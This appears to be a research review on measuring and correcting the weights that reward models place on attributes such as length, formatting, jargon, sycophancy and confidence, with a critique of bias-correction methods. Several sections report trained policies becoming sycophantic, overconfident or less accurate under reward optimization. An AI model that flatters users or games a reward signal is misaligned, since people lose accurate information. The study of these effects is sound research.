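A friend asks how their cake tasted, and it was awful. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used situations like this one to estimate the weights that language models put on being informative and being kind. They borrowed a model of polite speech that psychologists had fitted to people's choices in 2020. In it, a speaker chooses among phrases such as "terrible" and "not amazing" according to

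$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

The first term is the log-probability that the listener infers the speaker's true opinion. The second is the star rating the listener expects after hearing the phrase. The third rewards the speaker for appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The speaker chooses each phrase with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha U)$, where a higher $\alpha$ means more consistent choices, so this is a random utility model with several options.

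Suppose the cake deserves one star. After hearing "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.3 stars on average. After "not amazing", the probability is 0.3 and the expected rating is 2.4 stars. "Terrible" is therefore 0.98 units more informative and 1.1 stars less kind. If only the first two terms count and their weights add up to one, the speaker prefers "terrible" when the weight on informing exceeds 0.53. The psychological model measures both values in units, which most studies of values don't do, but it restricts the speaker to eight phrases.

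Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets with two methods, and estimated the weights throughout training. UltraFeedback, whose AI-generated labels emphasise following instructions and truthfulness, led to a higher weight on informing, while HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on kindness. The base model mattered more than the dataset, with Qwen putting more weight on informing than Llama whichever dataset was used. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training.

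The comparison of datasets is cleaner under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, than under proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs a reward model. Murthy and colleagues used ArmoRM as the reward model for every PPO run, so the dataset could affect those runs only through the prompts and an earlier stage of training on the chosen responses. In the PPO runs, all four combinations of base model and dataset ended with a similar projected balance, about 0.7 on a scale from wholly kind (0) to wholly informative (1). With DPO, Qwen ended near 1 and Llama stayed lower. The shared reward model might explain why the PPO runs converged, but the study measured policies and didn't estimate ArmoRM's own weights.

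Those weights would be simple to estimate. ArmoRM could score each of the eight phrases as a reply to the friend, for cakes of each quality from one to five stars, and a regression of the scores on the first two terms would give the relative weight it puts on information and kindness. Instructions can greatly change a policy's balance. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, report that commercial models favoured informing by default but became sycophantic when told to make someone feel good. A policy's weights therefore depend on both the model and the prompt. A test of ArmoRM should also vary how the friend asks, since "Be honest, how was it?" and "I made it for your birthday!" call for different answers.

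## Comparing a reward model's weights with people's

Measuring a reward model's weights doesn't show whether it weights length too heavily or candour too lightly. To judge that, a researcher needs a standard to compare the weights with. The standard could be what people choose, what they say matters to them, or what they would endorse on reflection, and these can differ. For example, someone asking whether old rice is safe to eat might choose a long, sympathetic reply, say that accuracy matters more than kindness, and wish after getting food poisoning that the reply had been blunt.

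### Choices, statements and reflection

People's choices are the obvious standard because reward models learn from them, and the same kind of regression gives people's weights. But choices depend on how the researcher asks. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked with four chatbots side by side, rated each conversation and then ranked the chatbots. The highest-rated chatbot also ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Both measures agreed even less with behaviour, such as which chatbot the person wrote to first.

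People can state preferences about qualities that rarely differ between two replies, but the same word can mean different things to different people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found conflicting definitions even of truthfulness, which nearly everyone claims to want. People also find their preferences hard to describe. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared prompts in which people described their preferences with records of their choices. As few as two choices were as predictive as the written prompt, and participants often picked the less accurate method when asked which to use.

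Reflection is the hardest standard to apply. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how much a person still supports the way things went when judging from their later preferences. The answer depends on when the researcher asks, and the definition doesn't specify how to ask. One approach is to make people think before they answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people made more stable statements when prompted to consider trade-offs, and it uses a language model to prompt people this way in conversation. The studies below measure choices and statements, which are much easier to collect.

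### Padding, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had people and models judge the same pairs of replies. The replies in each pair differed mainly in one of five attributes (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness), with 100 pairs for each. GPT-4o produced the replies by double rewriting (RATE). The questions for length, list structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing.

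Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the attributes. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expertise.

The table shows how often reward models and people preferred the reply with more of a given attribute. The figures for reward models are averages over four scalar models trained on Skywork's preference data.

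| Attribute | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Well under half |

The reward models didn't favour jargon, but people disliked it much more than the models did. On sycophancy, the reward models' preferences were close to people's, while three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time. Applying the judges' sycophancy result to scalar reward models would therefore have been wrong.

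The result for length seems to contradict the votes on Chatbot Arena, where people favoured longer replies. But the longer versions here were mostly padded, because GPT-4o had the same instruction as in the RATE experiments. People's weight on length can therefore be positive or negative depending on what the extra words add, so a fair comparison between a reward model and people must use the same texts.

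Formatting may explain some of the vagueness gap. In the one example the paper prints, the vague reply is a list of labelled points and the specific reply is ordinary prose. Reward models that prefer structure in nine pairs out of ten might choose the vague reply for its layout. People like structure about as much, but the three researchers who judged these pairs knew what the study was about and may have paid more attention to the lack of detail.

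Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how often a reward model disagreed with the human majority on individual pairs. The average was 39.4%. The rate was lowest for structure, at about 13%, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Part of this disagreement is noise in the human labels. The published agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so it can't fall below 67%. For length it was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the votes were unanimous. Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time, although the judges could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. A reward model can't closely match a majority this noisy, however good its weights are.

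Even the preference rates in the table don't measure weights, because they ignore the size of each gap in score. A reward model that added 0.01 to the score of every padded reply would score the padded reply higher 100% of the time, although a gap that small predicts that only 50.2% of annotators would prefer it. A better comparison would convert each gap into a predicted probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, average these probabilities over the pairs, and compare the result with the share of individual votes.

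### Tracing the biases to training data

To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response in a pair had list structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between the difference in each attribute and the choice of response averaged 0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The researchers conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in their training data into strong preferences.

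An imbalance in the training labels best explains the reward models' preferences about structure, but there the models agree with people. For jargon, the models chose the jargon-heavy reply less often than the annotators in the training data had. Length and vagueness correlated with annotators' choices about as strongly in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people preferred shorter and more specific replies. If the training labels already favored such replies, an imbalance in those labels can't be why the models prefer long and vague ones. The cause could be the base model or another attribute that tends to accompany long and vague text. Retraining on data balanced for each attribute would help identify the cause.

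### What people rewarded in 29,347 replies

The rewritten pairs isolate one attribute at a time. To see what people reward when everything varies, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026) analysed the PRISM data, collected in late 2023. PRISM's participants rated chatbots' replies without guidelines on what makes a reply good (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), so the ratings reflect their own standards more than a developer's.

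Participants first completed a survey, rating from 0 to 100 how important various attributes of AI responses were to them. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four chatbots answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every reply from 1 to 100. After the conversation, participants rated the reply they had liked best on seven of the survey's attributes and said how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. Chen and colleagues used 29,347 replies from 21 chatbots, rated by 1,396 people.

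They calculated twelve features from the text of each reply. Seven were text proxies for the seven attributes. For example, the proxy for factuality was the density of numbers and capitalized words, and the proxy for helpfulness was how close the reply's embedding was to the prompt's. The other five, including length, were features that the survey hadn't asked about. The regression was

$$R_j = a + \sum_k w_k\,f_{jk} + m_j + d_j + e_j$$

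where $R_j$ is the participant's rating of reply $j$, $f_{jk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in that reply, and $e_j$ is whatever the other terms don't explain. Each conversation has its own intercept $a$, so the regression compares only replies that the same person rated for the same prompt. The terms $m_j$ and $d_j$ adjust for which chatbot wrote the reply and where it appeared on the screen. The weights $w_k$ are in rating points per standard deviation of the feature within conversations.

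| Feature | Survey attribute it stands for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length (logarithm of words) | None | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Coherence (no cut-off or repeated text) | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the person's self-description | Values | 0.83 |
| Phrases that mark other viewpoints | Diversity | 0.65 |
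| Numbers and capitalized words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | None | 0.19 |
| Praise and validation | None | 0.09 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Warnings and caveats | Safety | 0.05 |

Length has the largest weight, although nobody asked the participants about it. A reply with one standard deviation more refusal language must be about 0.4 standard deviations longer to keep the same rating. The length weight was 1.7 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, so the trade-off between length and refusal language depends on the prompt.

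These results are all observational, so the length weight includes the value of any information that longer replies add. The text proxy for factuality doesn't measure whether a reply is true. PRISM's designers had told the chatbots to stay under 50 words, and the median reply had 57. At that length, another sentence probably often adds something useful, so the weight is weak evidence of whether people would rather read 800 words than 400.

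### Stated priorities and three measures of an attribute

If someone says that factuality matters more to them than other attributes do, do they also reward it more? Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight depend on the person's stated priorities, replacing $w_k$ with

$$w_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

Here $S_{ik}$ is how far person $i$ rated attribute $k$ above or below their own average, in standard deviations of their own ratings. A positive $\gamma_k$ means people who give attribute $k$ higher priority also reward it more. Estimates of $\gamma_k$ used three measures of each attribute.

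- The *text proxy* is the single feature in the table above, such as numbers and capitalized words for factuality.
- The *lens composite* combines all twelve features, weighted by how well each predicts people's perception of the attribute. The name comes from a psychological theory in which people judge a hidden quality through visible cues.
- The *aggregate profile* is how highly other participants rated the chatbot on the attribute. Every reply from the same chatbot gets the same value.

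The researchers built the composites and profiles from half of the participants and applied them to the other half, so that no one's ratings were used to predict those same ratings.

The average $\gamma_k$ was 0.09 with text proxies (standard error 0.08), 0.42 with lens composites, and 0.93 with aggregate profiles. The average for text proxies is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between profiles and proxies persisted across several checks, but the composites were not clearly different from either.

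Poor measurement is a simpler explanation for the low figure for text proxies than people not knowing what they value. The density of numbers and capitalized words had almost no relationship to whether people found a reply factual (0.01, on a scale like a correlation), while length had a stronger one (0.09). People who care about facts have no reason to reward capital letters, but they may reward length without realizing it if they judge factuality partly by length.

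Lens composites use the cues people seem to respond to, but they predicted new participants' perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12. Aggregate profiles are far more reliable because they average many people's opinions. They can also reflect qualities that none of the twelve features measure.

The profiles might only show that some chatbots are better at everything, since chatbots' scores on different attributes had an average correlation of 0.92. After Chen and colleagues removed this common quality, the average $\gamma_k$ fell to 0.29 but was still clearly above zero. The average was −0.06 when they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute. Stated priorities therefore match something specific in people's ratings, but they match a chatbot's reputation among other users. This doesn't establish that people who value factuality reward the more factual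 of two replies from the same chatbot.

People's explanations of individual choices have a similar limitation. How much people said an attribute mattered depended mainly on how well they thought the chosen reply did on it, and hardly at all on measured features such as length. An annotator who writes "I chose this because it was informative" may be describing a real impression without knowing that length helped create it.

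A researcher comparing a reward model with people therefore has to measure the attribute the same way for both. If the people's weight on factuality is based on how factual the responses seemed to them, and the reward model's is based on an answer key, the two weights can differ even when the reward model has learned the people's preferences perfectly.

### Differences between people

Using a single target also makes sense only if people want roughly the same thing. Chen and colleagues estimated how much people's weights vary, using a model that separates lasting differences between people from differences between one person's conversations. Participants differed most on length. The average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17, both in units of each person's own spread of ratings. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer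 shorter replies, other things being equal. People also differed on refusal language, coherence, lists and the density of numbers and names.

The researchers could measure this spread but couldn't reliably identify who was at which end of it. When they randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected from so little data, even if people's weights really do differ. For length, the expected correlation was 0.044 with about three conversations in each half. By the standard formula relating a test's reliability to its length, two estimates of a person's length weight would need roughly 65 conversations each to reach a correlation of 0.5, and about 260 each for 0.8.

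Personal information was almost useless for prediction. A regression with the same weights for everyone put 65.8% of pairs of unseen replies in the right order. Each kind of personal information the researchers added raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. Stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and demographics lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. Replacing the regression with a more flexible model, still identical for everyone, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

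The gain of 0.13 points came from people's written comments on their other conversations. Participants who had asked for shorter replies gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only comments from earlier conversations. Extrapolating from this, a person who asked for shorter replies in all their other conversations would have a length weight near zero. Relative priorities from the survey didn't predict the length weight, but the survey didn't ask about length. Asking people directly how long they like replies to be might work as well as using their comments.

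Kirk and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from personalization when they invited PRISM's participants back after two years. They had trained one policy on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also learned a separate representation of each person. Participants rated the personalized policy only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences, so changing tastes are probably not the main reason the benefit was small.

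The average human weight is a reasonable target for most purposes, as long as the researcher also reports how much people vary. A reward model with a slightly negative weight on length would suit some users but disappoint most. Human ratings are noisy, so it is safer to compare exchange rates than the weights themselves.

### Benchmarks for personalized reward models

Some benchmarks test whether a reward model can judge replies for a particular person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that addressed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Gemini-3-Flash, used as an LLM judge, had the highest accuracy in any subject area, at 75.94%. The best scalar reward model, InternLM2-7B, reached 74.95%.

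The main test gave the models no information about the user, so these scores don't measure personalization. The models could beat chance only by recognizing answers that most people would prefer. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal wishes and general quality, and their human ratings support that explanation. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, the preferred answers averaged 4.9 or more in two of the three subject areas and just under 4.9 in the third, while the rejected answers averaged between 4.3 and 4.6. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage in judging answers it had written.

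Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy improved when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely preferences, and it was often higher than with no history at all. This is evidence that reward models need a user's preferences stated explicitly. It doesn't show how they weigh those preferences against other attributes, because the benchmark records only which answer wins.

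### When matching people's choices isn't enough

A reward model that exactly reproduces people's average weights is faultless when judged by their choices, but it will also reward sycophancy if people do. In Kirk and colleagues' study, a language model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. With length held constant, an extra point for specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, and an extra point for sycophancy with one 2.3 points higher. At those weights, a chatbot could make up for losing one point of specificity by gaining about 2.2 points of sycophancy.

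Training on the participants' earlier ratings had also made the policies more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophancy reduced prosocial behaviour and users became emotionally attached to relationship-seeking chatbots. Their own experiment lasted less than an hour, so it can't show whether the participants would regret what they rewarded.

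The rewritten pairs suggest a different human weight on flattery, since crowdworkers chose the more sycophantic reply only about half the time. They were judging replies to a stranger's question, while Kirk and colleagues' participants were reading replies to their own messages, and people may enjoy being flattered more than watching someone else be flattered. The rewriting prompt also instructed GPT-4o not to be over the top. Whether a reward model overvalues flattery therefore depends on whose choices are used as the standard, and what people would endorse later is a further question.

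People's choices between matched texts are probably an adequate standard for length and formatting, since a person can tell immediately whether a reply was tedious to read. They are a much weaker standard for flattery, false confidence or unsafe reassurance, where the harm comes later or the person can't see the error. A developer could explain the consequences before asking people to choose again, for example that reheating doesn't destroy the toxin in old rice. If their choices change, the weights estimated from the informed choices are the better target.

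## Correcting a weight and checking the correction

If a reward model gives length more weight than people do, the developer has to decide how much of that weight to remove. In the first rice example, candour adds 1.0 to the score and each extra word adds 0.01, so a hundred extra words make up for a loss of candour. If people would need 250 extra words to make up for the same loss, the weight per word should be 0.004, and the correction should remove 0.006. Many correction methods are meant to reduce the weight to zero, which is right only if people don't care about length at all.

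### Ways to reduce a weight

A developer can add pairs of rewritten responses to the training data and train the reward model further. If the responses in each pair have the same content but differ by 100 words, the labels determine the length weight the model should learn. For a weight of 0.004 per word, the longer response should win about 60% of the pairs, because $\sigma(0.004 \times 100) = \sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$. If the longer response always loses, the model will learn to penalize length. A related method, RRM, needs no rewriting. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it pairs prompts with responses written for other prompts and labels those responses as the losers, so that a response can't win on polish alone.

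Correcting the score requires no retraining. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty for every character, such as 0.001, but a guessed penalty may be far from the reward model's actual length weight. The developer can instead estimate how much length contributes to the score and subtract that. Locally weighted regression fits a flexible curve for this estimate, so the effect of length can differ between short and long responses. If longer responses also tend to be better, both methods remove some of the reward for quality.

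A correction can also change the reward model's internal activations while it scores a response. *One Bias After Another* uses a linear correction of this kind, which worked for length and hedging but not for agreement with the user.

### Fixing the activations of selected neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct five style attributes at once: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of the response's words that also appear in the prompt. Their method has four steps:

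1. Run the reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench and record every neuron's activation after the last token.
2. For each attribute, calculate the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and the amount of the attribute. Select the $k$ neurons with the highest correlations and the $k$ with the lowest.
3. Find each selected neuron's median activation over the examples.
4. When scoring a new response, replace the selected neurons' activations with their medians and let the rest of the network calculate the score as usual.

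The difference between two corrected scores estimates a controlled direct effect, which is how much the two responses' scores would differ if the selected neurons were in the same state for both. Fixing a neuron also removes anything else it represents. For example, a neuron whose activation rises with length may also respond to completeness.

Each attribute can have a different number of neurons, chosen from seven options, which gives 16,807 combinations. An automated search tried 100 of them on the same 500 examples. It selected about 21,000 neurons (1.7% of the model's neurons) in GRM, which has 2 billion parameters, and 1,900 (less than 0.1%) in FsfairX.

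The table compares the method to a penalty of 0.001 per character and to locally weighted regression. The easy, normal and hard columns give accuracy on RM-Bench. The next column gives the rough exchange rate $b/\mu$ from the section on style, calculated from those accuracies. It is the value of the more elaborate style divided by the better response's average advantage in substance.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style relative to substance | RewardBench |
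|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 0.9 | 86.7% |
| FsfairX | Penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 0.5 | 89.7% |
| FsfairX | Regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −0.5 | 90.1% |
| FsfairX | Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 0.9 | 86.8% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 1.1 | 89.0% |
| GRM | Penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 0.8 | 89.1% |
| GRM | Regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 0.1 | 88.7% |
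| GRM | Fixed neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 1.0 | 89.1% |

Shinoda and colleagues present their method as reducing bias without performance trade-offs. On these benchmarks it avoids trade-offs mostly by changing very little, and FsfairX's exchange rate stays at 0.9. If the search chose settings for their accuracy on RewardBench, that would help explain why the intervention was so weak. The regression overcorrected FsfairX, which went from favouring elaborate responses to favouring plain ones. Its accuracy on RewardBench still rose by more than 3 points, so an overcorrected reward model can score higher on a standard benchmark.

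The method did better in policy training. Shinoda and colleagues used each version of the reward models to label responses to 60,000 prompts, then trained two language models on the labels with DPO. For Llama-3-8B with FsfairX's labels, fixing the neurons raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 49.7% to 51.2% and the length-controlled win rate from 37.8% to 39.5%, with almost no change in response length. The penalty made responses 21% shorter. It raised the length-controlled win rate more, to 44.0%, but lowered the ordinary win rate to 46.9%. Fixing the neurons raised the length-controlled rate in all four combinations of language model and reward model, and the ordinary rate in three.

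### Editing the final layer

*BiasReducer* leaves all of the network unchanged except the final layer, which turns the activations into a score. Liu and colleagues first train a small encoder to detect attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy in the activations, using measured differences between responses and controlled rewrites. For each attribute, they find the direction $C$ in which the activations vary with the encoder's measure of it. They then edit the final layer's parameters $v$:

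$$v' = v - \lambda\,\frac{v \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, movement along $C$ no longer affects the score. The chosen $\lambda$ is the one that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a set limit. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they vary with the score and how much each edit would change the score, then applies the top few edits. This step doesn't require knowing which responses people preferred.

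The table shows the average gain in accuracy across five scalar reward models, in percentage points.

| Method | RM-Bench, hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training with RRM | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Further training on rewritten pairs | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| BiasReducer, several edits | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |

The 18-point gain could come from a good correction or an excessive one, because Arena-StyleConflict includes only votes for the shorter reply. A reward model that always favoured the shorter reply would score 100%.

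The policy results are more convincing. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the original RM-Mistral-7B, its average response grew from 274 to 331 words, but it grew only to 285 with the edited version. An LLM judge found less sycophancy after training with the edited version and rated quality at 4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29 for the original. For Llama-3.2-3B, the edit reduced length and sycophancy and left quality about the same. These results don't include the policies' confidence or factual accuracy.

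### Subtraction on the audit set

A developer who has corrected a weight will probably measure it again on the audit set. Lamparth and colleagues show in *Reward Bias Substitution* why this proves so little. They start from the regression weights they call linear reliance, which divide the score into

$$r = \sum_k g_k a_k + e$$

where the remainder $e$ is uncorrelated with every attribute on the audit set. To correct attribute $i$, the developer subtracts its estimated contribution:

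$$r' = r - g_i a_i = \sum_{k \neq i} g_k a_k + e$$

The remainder hasn't changed, so a new regression on the same audit set gives attribute $i$ a weight of exactly zero and every other attribute the weight it had before. This follows from the algebra, whether or not the subtraction was a good idea.

A policy, however, learns from the scores of its own responses. In the ideal solution described earlier, the factor that multiplies each response's probability is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of attributes that are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. After training, the average of attribute $j$ is

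$$\mathbb{E}[a_j] = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \rho_{jk}\,w_k$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between attributes $j$ and $k$ in the starting policy's responses. Rewarding one attribute therefore also changes the others that tend to occur with it.

Suppose length and confidence each have a weight of 1, $\beta$ is 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because hedges add words. Training moves the average of each attribute to $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If the developer subtracts the length term before training, average length ends at −0.5 and average confidence at 1.0. The weight on confidence has not changed, but the policy's confidence rises twice as far above its starting level because the policy is no longer rewarded for the length that hedges add.

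In this example only the averages change, because the score is exactly a weighted sum. With real scores, the weights can change too. For instance, the earlier reward model rewards each doubling of length. Subtracting the 0.005 per word measured on short replies would create an average penalty of about 0.0044 for each extra word between 400 and 800 words.

### Different outcomes with identical audit results

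Suppose there is a third attribute, accuracy, which also has a weight of 1 and is the only one the developer cares about. On the audit set, where the three attributes are uncorrelated, subtracting length changes its weight from 1 to 0 and leaves the other two at 1. The table shows the results for four starting policies, using a slightly modified version of the example in Lamparth and colleagues' proof. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated in all four. The changes are for training on the corrected score relative to training on the original score.

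| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by 1 in all four cases, so the correction appears to work. The reward model, the correction and the audit set are also the same in each case, so no statistic calculated from the audit set can distinguish the outcomes, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in it. This impossibility result covers ranking accuracy, win rates and the weights themselves, and adding prompts or attributes to the audit set doesn't help.

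Bias substitution also includes cases where another unwanted attribute changes and quality stays the same. If neither changes, Lamparth and colleagues call the correction a "silent non-op". They also describe corrections whose outcome depends on the audit set. In a simulation where the score had a squared length term, the estimated length weight was 1.0 on one audit set and −1.4 on another with shorter responses. Subtracting the first estimate led to harmful substitution, and subtracting the second to contaminated success.

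Rankings can also hide a change in scale. In the example, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the scores on the audit set from 1.73 to 1.41. The penalty for drifting is then 22% larger relative to the scores, so the policy changes less in every respect. Rescaling the corrected scores to their original standard deviation separates this effect from a real shift in weight between attributes.

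A second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome from the attributes and true quality of responses from both trained policies. This is nearly true by definition, because those quantities define the outcomes. The impossibility result is more substantial, but it only shows that bad outcomes can go undetected, not how often they occur.

### A length penalty in training

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

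$$r' = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They ran the training four times with each $\lambda$ value of 0, 4 and 8, for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The table shows how the results changed as the penalty rose. TriviaQA has factual questions that need a written answer, while MMLU is multiple choice. The AUROC is the chance that the policy states more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

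| Measure | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The policies' responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have missed them. The policies did not give in to users' disagreement significantly more or less often, although Lamparth and colleagues had found elsewhere that responses endorsing a user's behaviour tend to be shorter.

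They classify this as harmful bias substitution. The 15-point fall in accuracy is more striking than the small rise in confidence, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Pressure to be brief may have reduced accuracy directly. The penalty was also a fixed number, not an estimate of the reward model's length weight. In *One Bias After Another*, a similar Skywork model's scores were only weakly correlated with length within prompts. There may have been little length bias to remove, and if so, the larger penalty mostly added a new reward for brevity. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can have serious side effects, but weaker evidence about the effects of a correctly sized one.

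### Tests of published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested locally weighted regression, a published length correction. After the correction, four of five reward models favoured shorter responses to the general instructions in AlpacaEval, with negative within-prompt correlations between score and length. All five favoured longer responses to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where the correlations were positive. When the corrected models chose among candidate responses, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two models and rose for two, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one model.

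They then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning:

- Five had at least one setting in which true quality fell, including two where the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. One of those two is the method in *One Bias After Another*, which Lamparth and Fein also worked on, and it still improved quality for four of five reward models.
- Twelve reported better quality from the optimized policy but didn't report changes in a stated list of other unwanted attributes.
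- The remaining thirteen didn't measure the optimized policy's quality at all.

None of the 30 gave enough evidence to show a successful mitigation by the definition above, and none measured how confident the optimized policy's responses were. Some of the twelve may well have been clean successes anyway. But confidence is an obvious attribute to check after a length correction, because a policy can easily shorten its responses by cutting hedges.

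### Checking a correction on optimized responses

The following procedure builds on Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations:

1. List the attributes to track, including ones the correction doesn't target. They suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Add the value attributes from the audit set and a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the reward model, such as an answer key.
2. Estimate all the weights on the audit set before and after the correction, with an intercept for each prompt. Record the standard deviation of the scores too.
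3. Sample perhaps 64 responses to each of several hundred new prompts. Have the original and corrected reward models each choose the best response from the same candidates. Repeat this with a policy from a different model family, because the outcome can depend on the starting policy.
4. Compare the two sets of chosen responses on accuracy and every listed attribute.
5. If the reward model is for training, run short training runs with both versions and make the same comparison.
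6. Estimate all the weights again on the optimized responses.

Step 6 requires several responses per prompt because it compares responses to the same prompt. The developer can draw several samples from each trained policy, or split the 64 candidates into four batches and keep the best response from each.

If accuracy falls, the developer should repeat the test with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the correction. If one of these gives better accuracy than the original reward model, the full correction was too large. If none does, the attribute was probably helping to identify good responses, and a smaller subtraction won't solve the problem. The developer should also interpret any rise in confidence alongside accuracy, since a policy that is right more often should express less doubt.

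Small losses of accuracy take many prompts to detect. Suppose exactly one of the two chosen answers is correct for 20% of the prompts. Detecting a 15-point fall with 80% probability then takes about 60 prompts, but detecting a 3-point fall takes about 1,700. Tracking more attributes also produces more false alarms. With ten independent attributes and a 5% test for each, at least one will appear to change 40% of the time when none has. Lamparth and colleagues accept false alarms to miss fewer real shifts, so it makes sense to repeat the test on new prompts before rejecting a correction.

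### What cheaper checks can show

Measuring all the weights again on the audit set is still worthwhile, because only subtraction is guaranteed to leave the other weights there unchanged. Retraining, fixing neurons or editing the final layer can change any of them. A correction that lowers accuracy or reverses a weight on the audit set probably isn't worth testing in training.

A developer can also label a sample of the starting policy's responses and calculate how the attributes correlate. In the linear model, removing a weight $w_i$ changes the average of attribute $j$ by $-\rho_{ij}w_i/\beta$. The predicted size of the change is unreliable for real reward models, but the developer can use its sign to decide which attributes to watch. For example, if shorter responses are usually more confident, removing a reward for length will probably raise confidence.

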